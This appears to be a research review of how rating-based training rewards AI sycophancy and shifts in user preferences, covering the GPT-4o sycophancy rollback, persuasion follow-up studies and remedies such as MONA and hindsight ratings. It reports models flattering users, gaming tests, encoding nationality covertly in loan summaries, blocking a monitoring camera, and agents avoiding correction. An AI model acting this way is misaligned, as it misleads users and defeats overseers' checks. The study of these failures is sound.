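In the second imagined-conflict experiment, Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Labeling a reply as human-written raised its quality rating by 0.64 points, as much as taking the user's side had in the first experiment. Both groups read the same AI-written texts, so a difference in quality couldn't explain the increase. But supportive replies changed people's view of the conflict just as much when people believed an AI had written them.

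Not every surface feature has this effect. In the first experiment, the researchers also rewrote the replies to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same. This did not significantly affect rated quality after a correction for testing several outcomes.

An older worry is that an answer's length may sway its rating. Wen and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model fitted to votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The trained model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

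Features like these matter for public chatbot rankings because the best-known rankings depend on votes. Chatbot Arena ranks models by how often visitors prefer their answers, and companies have used its results to evaluate, train and advertise their products. Wen and colleagues object that the voters are often untrained and anonymous and may spend only about a minute on a comparison. In their own training run on Arena votes, approval rose by 9.4 points with little gain in accuracy, which supports their objection. But the run involved only one small model and one reward model, so we can't infer from it how much of a current model's rank comes from style.

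A little arithmetic shows how much style could matter. On the Elo scale, a way of scoring players that comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose that voters who see the same answer in two layouts choose the neater one 60 per cent of the time, which is an invented figure. The layout is then worth

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 70$$

points, without any difference in content. Analysts can try to remove such an advantage by adding a term for style to the Bradley–Terry equation:

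$$\ln \frac{P(\text{rater picks } A)}{P(\text{rater picks } B)} = r(A) - r(B) + \beta\,\big(s(A) - s(B)\big)$$

where s measures a feature such as length and β is how strongly it attracts votes. The scores r then compare the models as if their answers had been equally long.

Votes alone can't show why β is positive. Voters may find longer answers more useful, in which case the adjustment discards a real preference, or they may mistake length for thoroughness, in which case it removes an error. If thorough answers also tend to be long, β will include some of the effect of their quality. Separating these explanations would require checking the answers independently, as Wen and colleagues did, or asking voters again after they had checked the answers themselves.

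### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings affected a commercial product, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, at two stages. During training, OpenAI added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Before the launch, it also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the new model.

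According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company chose to follow the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. On Sunday, partly in response to user feedback, it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

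Besides using the thumbs data, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

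Unlike the advice experiments, this case involved training, and the raters were ordinary users who weren't taking part in a study of flattery. But it is a much weaker measurement. The only independent check on quality was the testers' unease, and neither account gives figures for how far ratings rose or how much more the model flattered people. Because the company made several changes at once, nobody outside it can work out the effect of the thumbs data alone.

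The users in the A/B test may have been misled about the quality of the answers, or they may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it anyway. Perhaps they would have tired of it within a week, or perhaps the wider public was harder to please. The test was also an outer loop of the kind discussed in the previous section, so it could have favoured flattery even if the thumbs signal had played no part in training.

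### Thumbs-up ratings and regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated classifier looked for three risks: that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would hand over moral judgments to Claude, or that the user would let Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages. The study calls this "disempowerment potential" because a conversation might have these effects, but no one knows whether it did.

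Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation. This held in every subject area the researchers looked at. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, even the most common severe risk, the risk to beliefs, came up in fewer than one in a thousand.

A smaller set of conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or accepted its moral judgments in ways that didn't reflect their own values.

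Examples from the unrated sample help explain the difference. In about fifty cases, people had sent messages to partners, relatives or exes that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and they often regretted it immediately. One said, "It wasn't me." In another group of about the same size, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some had ended relationships or lost money over these theories, and most still believed them.

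This makes sense if ratings depend on what raters know at the time. Someone whose message has gone badly knows that the advice was poor, while someone with a new false belief has no reason to complain and may even be grateful. But the study compares different conversations, mostly between different people, and doesn't follow anyone from an enthusiastic rating to later regret. The classifier also often relied on expressions of regret to identify the second kind of harm, so the low ratings in that group are partly a result of how it was selected.

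The high ratings have other possible explanations. Each rating covered an entire conversation, and there was no way to tell how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may rate it generously whatever it tells them. Some may also sincerely want to hand over a decision, a possibility Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The only measure of quality independent of the users was the classifier, which makes mistakes. In the conspiracy cases, the effects did outlast a reply and lead people to act, but these were changes in belief, and single conversations can't show whether people's wants changed too.

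Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would pass the users' bias on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited risky replies, such as a request for a verdict on someone's partner, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of several replies. The more replies there are to choose from, the more strongly the pick reflects the reward model's scores, so if those scores favoured risky replies, the share of risky replies among the picks should have risen with the number available.

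Selecting replies with the reward model barely changed the rate of risky replies in either direction. Two artificial selectors, one that always picked a risky reply when it could and one that always avoided them, confirmed that the rate could have risen or fallen. The reward model therefore didn't show the strong bias of the raw thumbs-up data, but it didn't protect against risky replies either. The grading was noisy and the prompts were unrepresentative, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

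This and the GPT-4o case suggest that how much bias in users' ratings affects the model depends on what else goes into the reward. In that case, OpenAI blamed a weakened primary reward signal as well as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

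## Evidence that AI systems change what people want, and for how long

Researchers can show in a single session that an answer swayed its rater, but showing that a system changed what someone wants takes longer, because the change has to outlast the interaction and appear in choices about other things. A convincing study would randomly assign people to use the system or not, follow up with both groups weeks or months later, and look at what they choose among items the system never showed them. Ideally, the users would also spend some time without the system before the follow-up, since their choices might otherwise reflect only a recent conversation.

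Very few studies do all of this, and most of them measure opinions or beliefs, which are only indirect evidence about wants.

### What the usual measures leave open

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with artificial characters. Of the 439 people who completed the second survey, 108 had stopped using the service, and those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed. Heavy use may have made people want the service more, or people who already wanted it more may have used it more and stayed longer. The study had no control group, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

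A person's opinions can change without any change in what they want. Someone who wants less traffic may stop supporting a new road after reading that new roads soon fill up.

Much of the effect of AI persuasion seems to be of this kind. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. It was much less effective when researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments. Removing the instruction to persuade, while still letting the AI give facts, made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect either. If facts account for most of the effect, the conversations are probably changing beliefs more than wants.

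Beliefs can also change back when someone supplies better information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, but later corrections reversed the increase. Corrections can't refute a preference, such as a liking for crime clips, in the same way. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the AI for misleading them.

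Behaviour is closer to what people want than opinion is. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found that conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. Effects on opinions may be a poor guide to effects on behaviour, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the two could be uncorrelated.

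### How quickly persuasion fades

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far. In three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them to agree, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In a fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to donate to the charity Save the Children, and people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give.

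In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered. The table compares each effect with that of the control conversation.

| What people decided | Persuader | Effect right after | Effect at follow-up | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy | AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| Agreement with a policy | Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable | 5 to 10 months |
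| Donation out of £1 | AI | 21.3 pence | Not detectable | About 4.5 months |
| Donation out of £1 | Professional canvasser | 6.6 pence | Not detectable | About 4.5 months |

The AI's effect on opinions persisted at about 14 per cent of its original size. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain by careless answers or by people telling researchers what the researchers want to hear. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

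The donation experiment comes closer to measuring what people want, because participants made a new decision about money at the follow-up. It found no lasting effect, even though the AI had been more than three times as effective as the canvassers on the day. A conversation can persuade someone to give most of a pound to a charity without making them more generous to it a few months later. The sums were small, and the follow-up could have missed a slight change.

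Most of the fading seems to happen early. In an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained one month after people talked to GPT-4o. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60 per cent a month, almost none would be left after ten months, yet 14 per cent remained. This suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the longest follow-up of such conversations before 2026 was two months, in research on talking people out of conspiracy theories.

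All of these participants had agreed to a conversation with somebody who would argue with them. A chatbot that influences people while they use it for other things is closer to the worry about training. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used the same chatbot without this change, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

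Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The figures show how large the effects were, not how long they last. The open conversation came after the period with the ordinary chatbot, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of covert arguments from the early weeks. If it later shrank to 14 per cent of its original size, as the effect did in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain, not much more than the effect of the covert arguments.

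Openness itself is unlikely to explain the gap, because a warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*. The amount of argument probably matters more. An AI in Hackenburg's experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over the best-prepared debaters. A covert chatbot can argue its case only when the topic comes up, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day.

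Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. If eight weeks of effort move opinions by one point, a system also has little incentive to change them to raise its later ratings. But political opinions are among the things people hold most firmly, and this chatbot was following an instruction. A system trained on the outcome might have found a more effective method than arguing, or something easier to change than views on economic policy.

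### Coming to want more AI

The clearest evidence that AI changes what people want concerns their desire for AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot had five versions that differed in how much it tried to form a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, talking about its supposed feelings or showing a personal interest.

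The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait in measured steps. They assigned people to versions at random, so differences between the groups can't come from lonelier people choosing a warmer chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues examined whether liking and wanting would diverge. Psychologists use "liking" for the pleasure of an experience and "wanting" for the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as can happen with gambling or drugs. The table compares the warm, relationship-seeking versions with the cold, relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

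| What users reported | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |

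People who used a warm chatbot for a month enjoyed it less over time, but they felt sadder when conversations ended and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not discernibly benefit. The effects were strongest for moderately warm versions, because very warm ones put people off.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so it should be interpreted with some caution. It is also easier to state an intention to seek companionship than to act on it. Even so, this is a change in what people want, and it extends beyond the chatbot they used.

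The difference between liking and wanting matters for training because different signals capture each. If developers ask for a score after each conversation, the total over many sessions would favour warmth less than the first score does, because the warm chatbot's lead shrinks by more than half in a month. Kirk and colleagues similarly conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. If developers count return visits instead, and people come back because they want to, whether or not they enjoy it, a longer horizon could favour the warm chatbot more. The experiment didn't train a model on either signal, so this remains a prediction.

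Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found another case in which people's ratings didn't match what they wanted. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them a human or an AI to text with for five minutes, so only some got the partner they had chosen. They told all participants which one they had. The two experiments used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, and the final analysis included 944 people.

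Participants who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's, but those who had wanted a human did not. Talking to the AI still made both groups more willing to choose it next time.

These measurements came straight after the conversation. In a study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues followed 981 people for longer. Participants talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days, some about personal matters, some about impersonal ones and some about whatever they liked. Their preferences for whom to talk to about personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal, so familiarity with the software alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

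Learning could still account for much of the shift. Participants in the shorter experiments expected beforehand that an AI would give less emotional support than a human. A person who finds that the AI listens better than expected may choose it more often while still wanting the same thing, someone to listen. In the terms of the road example, they have changed their mind about the means. This distinction may matter little to the friends they no longer call.

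*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested what happens when people stop using AI. Some participants gave it up for a period and then resumed their usual habits. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still using AI less, and they were less lonely than the comparison group. The usage records came from 172 people in the group that took the break, and 442 people across the study answered the final survey.

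AI use did not return to its old level in the two weeks after the break, so part of the wish to use AI may depend on continued use. The break may also have made room for other habits, since participants spent more time with other people during it. Problematic use fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.079). Together with the month-long experiments, this experiment suggests that wanting AI can grow with exposure and shrink without it. Such a change can last for years in someone who keeps using AI but may fade if they stop.

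### One conversation, months later

A medical experiment comes closest to meeting all the conditions for showing lasting change, although its researchers didn't set out to study taste. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients got a link to a health chatbot that stopped working when their doctor's visit ended. Patients with the chatbot had more diagnostic tests. The researchers also looked at the same patients' visits between October and December 2025, three to six months after the experiment.

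Patients who had used the chatbot saw doctors no more often than the others did, but they still had more tests when they went. By then, their visits were more likely to concern conditions unrelated to the one they had discussed with the chatbot, so the effect had carried over to new problems. A change in doctors' behaviour is an unlikely cause, because the experiment had no lasting effect on how doctors practised or on patients without access to the chatbot.

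This study has a control group, a long delay, decisions about new matters and a period without the original system, but it's still unclear what changed in the patients. *Directional AI Advice* suggests that they may have kept consulting other AI tools on their own, or that a single exposure may have durably shifted the preferences and requests they bring to a doctor. They may also simply have learned that certain tests exist. And since a doctor has to order each test, the number of tests isn't a pure measure of what patients want.

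In both experiments, a brief exchange was followed by a later decision, but the effect on donors disappeared while the effect on patients persisted. One guess is that a patient who has once asked for a test and got it has learned a way of dealing with doctors that is useful at every visit, while a donor has no comparable reason to remember a conversation about a charity.

### What a simulated recommender can show

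In all these experiments, researchers decided what the system would do, so the results show how far AI can change people but not whether training would lead a system to do so. The best-known evidence on that question is a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, in which a Q-learning recommender learned to polarise its users. The details of the simulation show how much of this result came from learning and how much from assumption.

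The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one simulated user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other kinds. The programmers also wrote a rule that makes users more partisan. Each right-wing article that a left-wing user sees raises that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. Left-wing articles likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing ones.

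With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent about the first quarter of the session mostly showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. For the remaining half, it showed left-wing articles, which the user had by then become keener on. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. It gave centrists what they already liked because, under the rule, nothing it showed them could make them easier to please.

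A rough calculation shows how the middle phase can increase total clicks. If the recommender shows the strong left user eight right-wing articles, each with a 10 per cent chance of a click instead of 40 per cent, it loses about 2.4 clicks. With 22 recommendations left, it recovers the loss if the chance of a click on a left-wing article rises by more than 2.4/22, or about 11 percentage points, from 40 to just under 51 per cent. That is well short of the maximum. If the session ended after the eighth recommendation, the recommender could not recover the lost clicks.

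The strategy also worked on simulated users the recommender had not been trained on, and repeated training runs kept producing it, even though polarising users brought little advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a simple rule that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has done best. That rule got a similar number of clicks and showed only a few polarising articles, by chance. This policy was safer, but the training objective did not favour it.

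The simulation can't show that real people respond this way, because its programmers wrote the rule for how simulated people respond. They based that rule on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing a lot of content from the other side on social media can make people more polarised.

Experiments with conversations suggest the opposite. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. It reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of increasing it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. If articles had the same effect, showing right-wing articles to left-wing users would make them less keen on left-wing ones, and the recommender would lose clicks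 in two ways during its middle phase.

The conversation experiments don't refute the rule, because a person skimming a hostile headline may well react differently from one who spends fifteen minutes in a polite exchange. But the experiments do show that the strategy depends on an effect whose direction varies with the setting. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted and say it contributes less to understanding how the problem would appear in practice. For example, their simulated users never change their minds because of anything outside the feed. To find out whether a real feed changes its readers, researchers would have to vary what it shows to randomly chosen people and then observe what those people choose elsewhere.

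### Is there a lasting preference to change?

All of this assumes that people have preferences for a system to change. Some psychologists doubt it. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people who choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one nevertheless put a higher price on the unlikely large one, so which bet they seem to prefer depends on how one asks. According to the constructed-preference view, this is normal because people often have no ready-made ranking to consult and work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The students whose bids followed the digits of their social security numbers seem to have done the same, and so may many of the raters who, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, improvise their responses.

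If that is right, the distinction between the two effects looks doubtful. All influence would be momentary, because every expressed preference is momentary. The reader who picks up the magazine with the crime story would just be constructing another preference in circumstances that resemble the earlier ones.

The methods developers use to learn from ratings make the difficulty worse. A reward model is fitted to ratings that reflect a mixture of preferences, beliefs and moods, which Carroll and colleagues call a cognitive state. A rating of four out of five may come from a lasting taste, a mistaken belief or a good mood, and the model receives the same number each time. Even if people have stable preferences, ratings alone don't reveal them.

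Clicks have a related weakness, because they can change when a person's preferences haven't. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes a person who opens a music service at work wanting calm music but also likes a distracting singer. In Shirali's model, the person decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulsively how long to continue. Suppose this person listens to the singer for 30 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. A service that maximises listening time gains more by offering the singer unless the listener turns the singer down more than two times in three. The logs will then show more and more of the singer, as if the listener's taste had changed, even though the model keeps the listener's interests fixed for the whole session. By the same reasoning, a year of clicks on crime clips isn't enough to show that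 the reader of the news feed has come to want them.

The constructed-preference view is a serious objection to the idea that people store a fixed ranking in their heads, but a much weaker objection to measuring change. People construct answers from things such as memories, habits, beliefs about the options and the reasons they gave last time. A system can alter these materials, and people will then tend to construct different answers later, even to questions about things the system never mentioned. Researchers can detect this by comparing the choices of people who used the system with those of a control group, without having to find a stored preference.

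Two ratios describe the result:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{difference between the groups at follow-up}}{\text{difference between the groups right after use}}$$

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{difference in choices about new items}}{\text{difference in choices about items the system showed}}$$

In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's effect on policy opinions had a persistence of about 0.14 after a median of ten months. If the effect of a confident tone wears off overnight, its persistence is near 0. If a reader's new taste for crime stories is as strong a year later, and as strong in a bookshop as on the feed, the change scores near 1 on both measures. The patients who had more tests for unrelated conditions would count as changed by these measures, whether or not they can be said to prefer tests.

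The ratios don't show whether a taste, a belief or a habit is responsible. To test for a belief, researchers can correct it and see whether the choice reverts, as it did in the conspiracy experiments when Costello and colleagues followed false claims with corrections. To test for a habit, they can weaken it by taking the system away for a while. If a difference remains after both checks, the most plausible explanation is that people's wants changed. Either check alone leaves the other explanation open. The deactivation experiment removed the system but didn't correct any beliefs, and Shi and colleagues measured choices while people were still talking to the AI or had only just stopped.

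How long a change must persist to count as "lasting" also depends on why one is asking. A person worried about their own character may care only about changes that last for years, whereas training rewards a change if it lasts until the next rating that counts. An opinion shift that retains 40 per cent of its size after a month could raise rewards in a system that adds up clicks over several weeks, even if the shift has almost disappeared by the end of the year.

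## What each training remedy removes and what it leaves

To stop training from rewarding momentary influence or lasting preference change, developers can shorten the horizon, delay the rating, replace the rater with an evaluator that outputs can't affect, or penalise the change itself. Most of these remedies work against one effect but leave the other at least partly rewarded.

### Short horizons with a forecast

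A horizon of 1 removes the reward for changing what someone will want later, but it also removes the reward for anything else that takes time. A tutoring system trained this way has no reason to set an exercise that will help the student next week. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, fills the gap with an overseer's forecast. At each step i, training maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

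where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what the action led to. The exercise earns approval because it looks likely to help, whatever the student's marks do afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three artificial tasks, using the same rewards for each step. In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that earned reward for passing them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so a trivial program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it was never shown. The MONA model had a lower measured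 reward but wrote better programs.

In the loan task, ordinary training taught the model to encode the applicant's nationality in the wording of its summary, which it then used to make its decision. One summary described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, while another described an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern. The model trained with MONA got about the best score possible without using nationality, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

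In the third task, an agent on a grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, earning almost two points instead of almost one. With a horizon of 1 and an accurate forecast, the agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended. When the researchers made the forecast less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still did the task without cheating.

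Each of these tricks takes at least two steps that increase reward only in combination, which is how Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking. They aim to reduce it to the simpler problem of single-step reward hacking. Changing someone's tastes now to get better ratings later is a multi-step strategy, so MONA should remove the incentive for it. That conclusion depends on the causal argument, because none of the experiments included a person whose preferences could change.

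Swaying a rater within one answer takes a single step, so MONA does not prevent it and can make it easier. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

The system can also still learn to change users' lasting preferences, because an overseer who thinks a habit-forming feature is a good idea will reward it. If one step covers a whole conversation, its single rating can still reward the early turns for changing what the user wants. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

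MONA would change little in ordinary chatbot training, which usually has a horizon of 1 already. It matters more when developers train models on long tasks, but there it can also keep models from learning good actions whose value an overseer doesn't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future models whose plans people can't follow, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

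### Rating after the consequences are known

A chatbot tells a shopper that a television has an 8K screen, and the shopper gives the chatbot five stars. When the television arrives and the screen isn't 8K, the shopper would give the chatbot two. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the second rating instead of the first. Real purchases take time and can cost people money, so the researchers simulate the purchases. A language model plays the shopper and decides what to buy, a "world model" supplies the outcome, and the simulated shopper then rates the conversation.

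The difference lies in whose beliefs about the world enter the rating:

$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[\,U(s,z)\,] \qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether the screen is 8K, and z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. U is the expected value to the shopper of what they go on to do. The shopper's belief b depends on z, so the chatbot can improve an immediate rating by making false claims. If developers leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the model's belief P doesn't depend on the conversation, so the chatbot can't gain by making P less accurate, even when P is already wrong. The method stops the chatbot's output from affecting the rating through beliefs about the outcome. The output can still affect the rating by changing what the shopper buys and therefore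 the outcome, which is how good advice earns its reward.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper couldn't. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. After training on immediate ratings, a small Llama 2 model received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its advice was worth −0.71 to shoppers. After training on hindsight ratings, its average rating was 0.41 and its advice was worth 0.18. The advice was still worth 0.12 when Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own model as the world model instead of one ten times larger.

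Two hundred people then shopped with one of two chatbots based on Llama 3, each trained on a different kind of simulated rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

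The ratings in the first row are almost equal, so a developer couldn't have used them to tell which chatbot was misleading people. This is good evidence that hindsight removes one kind of momentary influence, false beliefs that the outcome exposes. It is less likely to remove flattery, because a delivery doesn't show a customer that the compliments were empty. On a standard test of how much a model's answers shift with users' stated preferences, hindsight training lowered the score only from 0.685 to 0.667.

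The study can't show what hindsight does about lasting changes in preference, because the researchers told each participant what to look for. Their theory also assumes that preferences stay fixed. Under that assumption, looking N steps ahead misjudges the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this limit falls from 9 when N is 0 to about 1.1 when N is 20 and 0.05 when N is 50, so more hindsight tightens the guarantee as long as preferences stay fixed. If preferences change, the guarantee no longer applies, because the person giving the rating no longer has the preferences the formula assumes.

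Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confident tone adds 2 points to an answer's rating and that this bonus halves every day. Another answer starts the user on a new taste, which gradually raises that answer's rating by up to 3 points, closing half of the remaining gap each week. If the user rates immediately, the tone earns 2 points and the new taste earns none. After a week, the bonuses are 0.02 and 1.5, and after four weeks they are practically 0 and 2.8. A real delay therefore removes the reward for the effect that fades and creates one for the effect that lasts, just as conversion was rewarded when Bob gave his rating afterwards.

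In a simulated delay, the rater doesn't live through those four weeks. Someone who reads "a month from now you will be watching crime clips for three hours a day" judges that prospect with today's tastes and may well object. A simulation can therefore expose lasting change better than waiting does, unless a language model does the rating and answers as the changed user would. But it is worse at removing momentary influence, because a good mood has no time to wear off.

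Farquhar and colleagues also object to hindsight because when a reward depends on what an output led to, the output can earn reward by influencing those later events. The loan model did this when it steered a frozen decision-maker. Hindsight also doesn't make changing a person's tastes less rewarding over a long horizon. In the example with three chatbot strategies, correcting the rater's error at a horizon of 3 made taste-shaping the best strategy.

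### Judging by an evaluator the output cannot reach

Instead of moving the rating, developers can keep the evaluator out of the system's reach. A system that plans ahead normally scores each future step with the reward function that will be in force by then. Current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, uses the function in force at the time of the decision, k:

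$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

where m is the last step. An action at time k can't change $\Theta_k$, so altering the reward function no longer earns a higher score directly.

Influencing its reward function can still benefit an agent indirectly, because a new function would change how it acts later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current function. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, such an agent starts with a faulty function, avoids the user who would correct it, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always follow its current function has no reason to protect it. It neither avoids the user nor changes the settings itself, so the user corrects the function and the agent ends up collecting diamonds.

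If we replace the reward function with a reader's tastes, the first agent resembles a feed that stops its readers from developing new interests, and the second resembles a feed with no incentive to preserve or change their interests. But the argument holds only if the reward function is "private", meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. People's tastes aren't private, because they also determine what people click on, buy and recommend to friends. Scoring a feed by its readers' earlier tastes therefore doesn't help much if the score is calculated from their later clicks, which reflect any change in those tastes.

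A counterfactual reward function is the one that would have resulted if the system had followed a fixed, harmless policy. On the grid, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can work out that the user would then have corrected its settings, so it collects diamonds. A news feed could score its articles by the tastes its readers would have had after a year with a neutral feed, which developers might estimate from a control group. The feed would gain nothing by changing its readers' tastes, but it would also fail to adapt to changes they welcome. If a reader came to love opera through the feed, it would still choose articles to suit the tastes they would have had with the neutral feed.

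Everitt and colleagues point out that such a system still has an incentive to learn the counterfactual function. That is usually desirable, but it could lead the system to interrogate the user forcefully.

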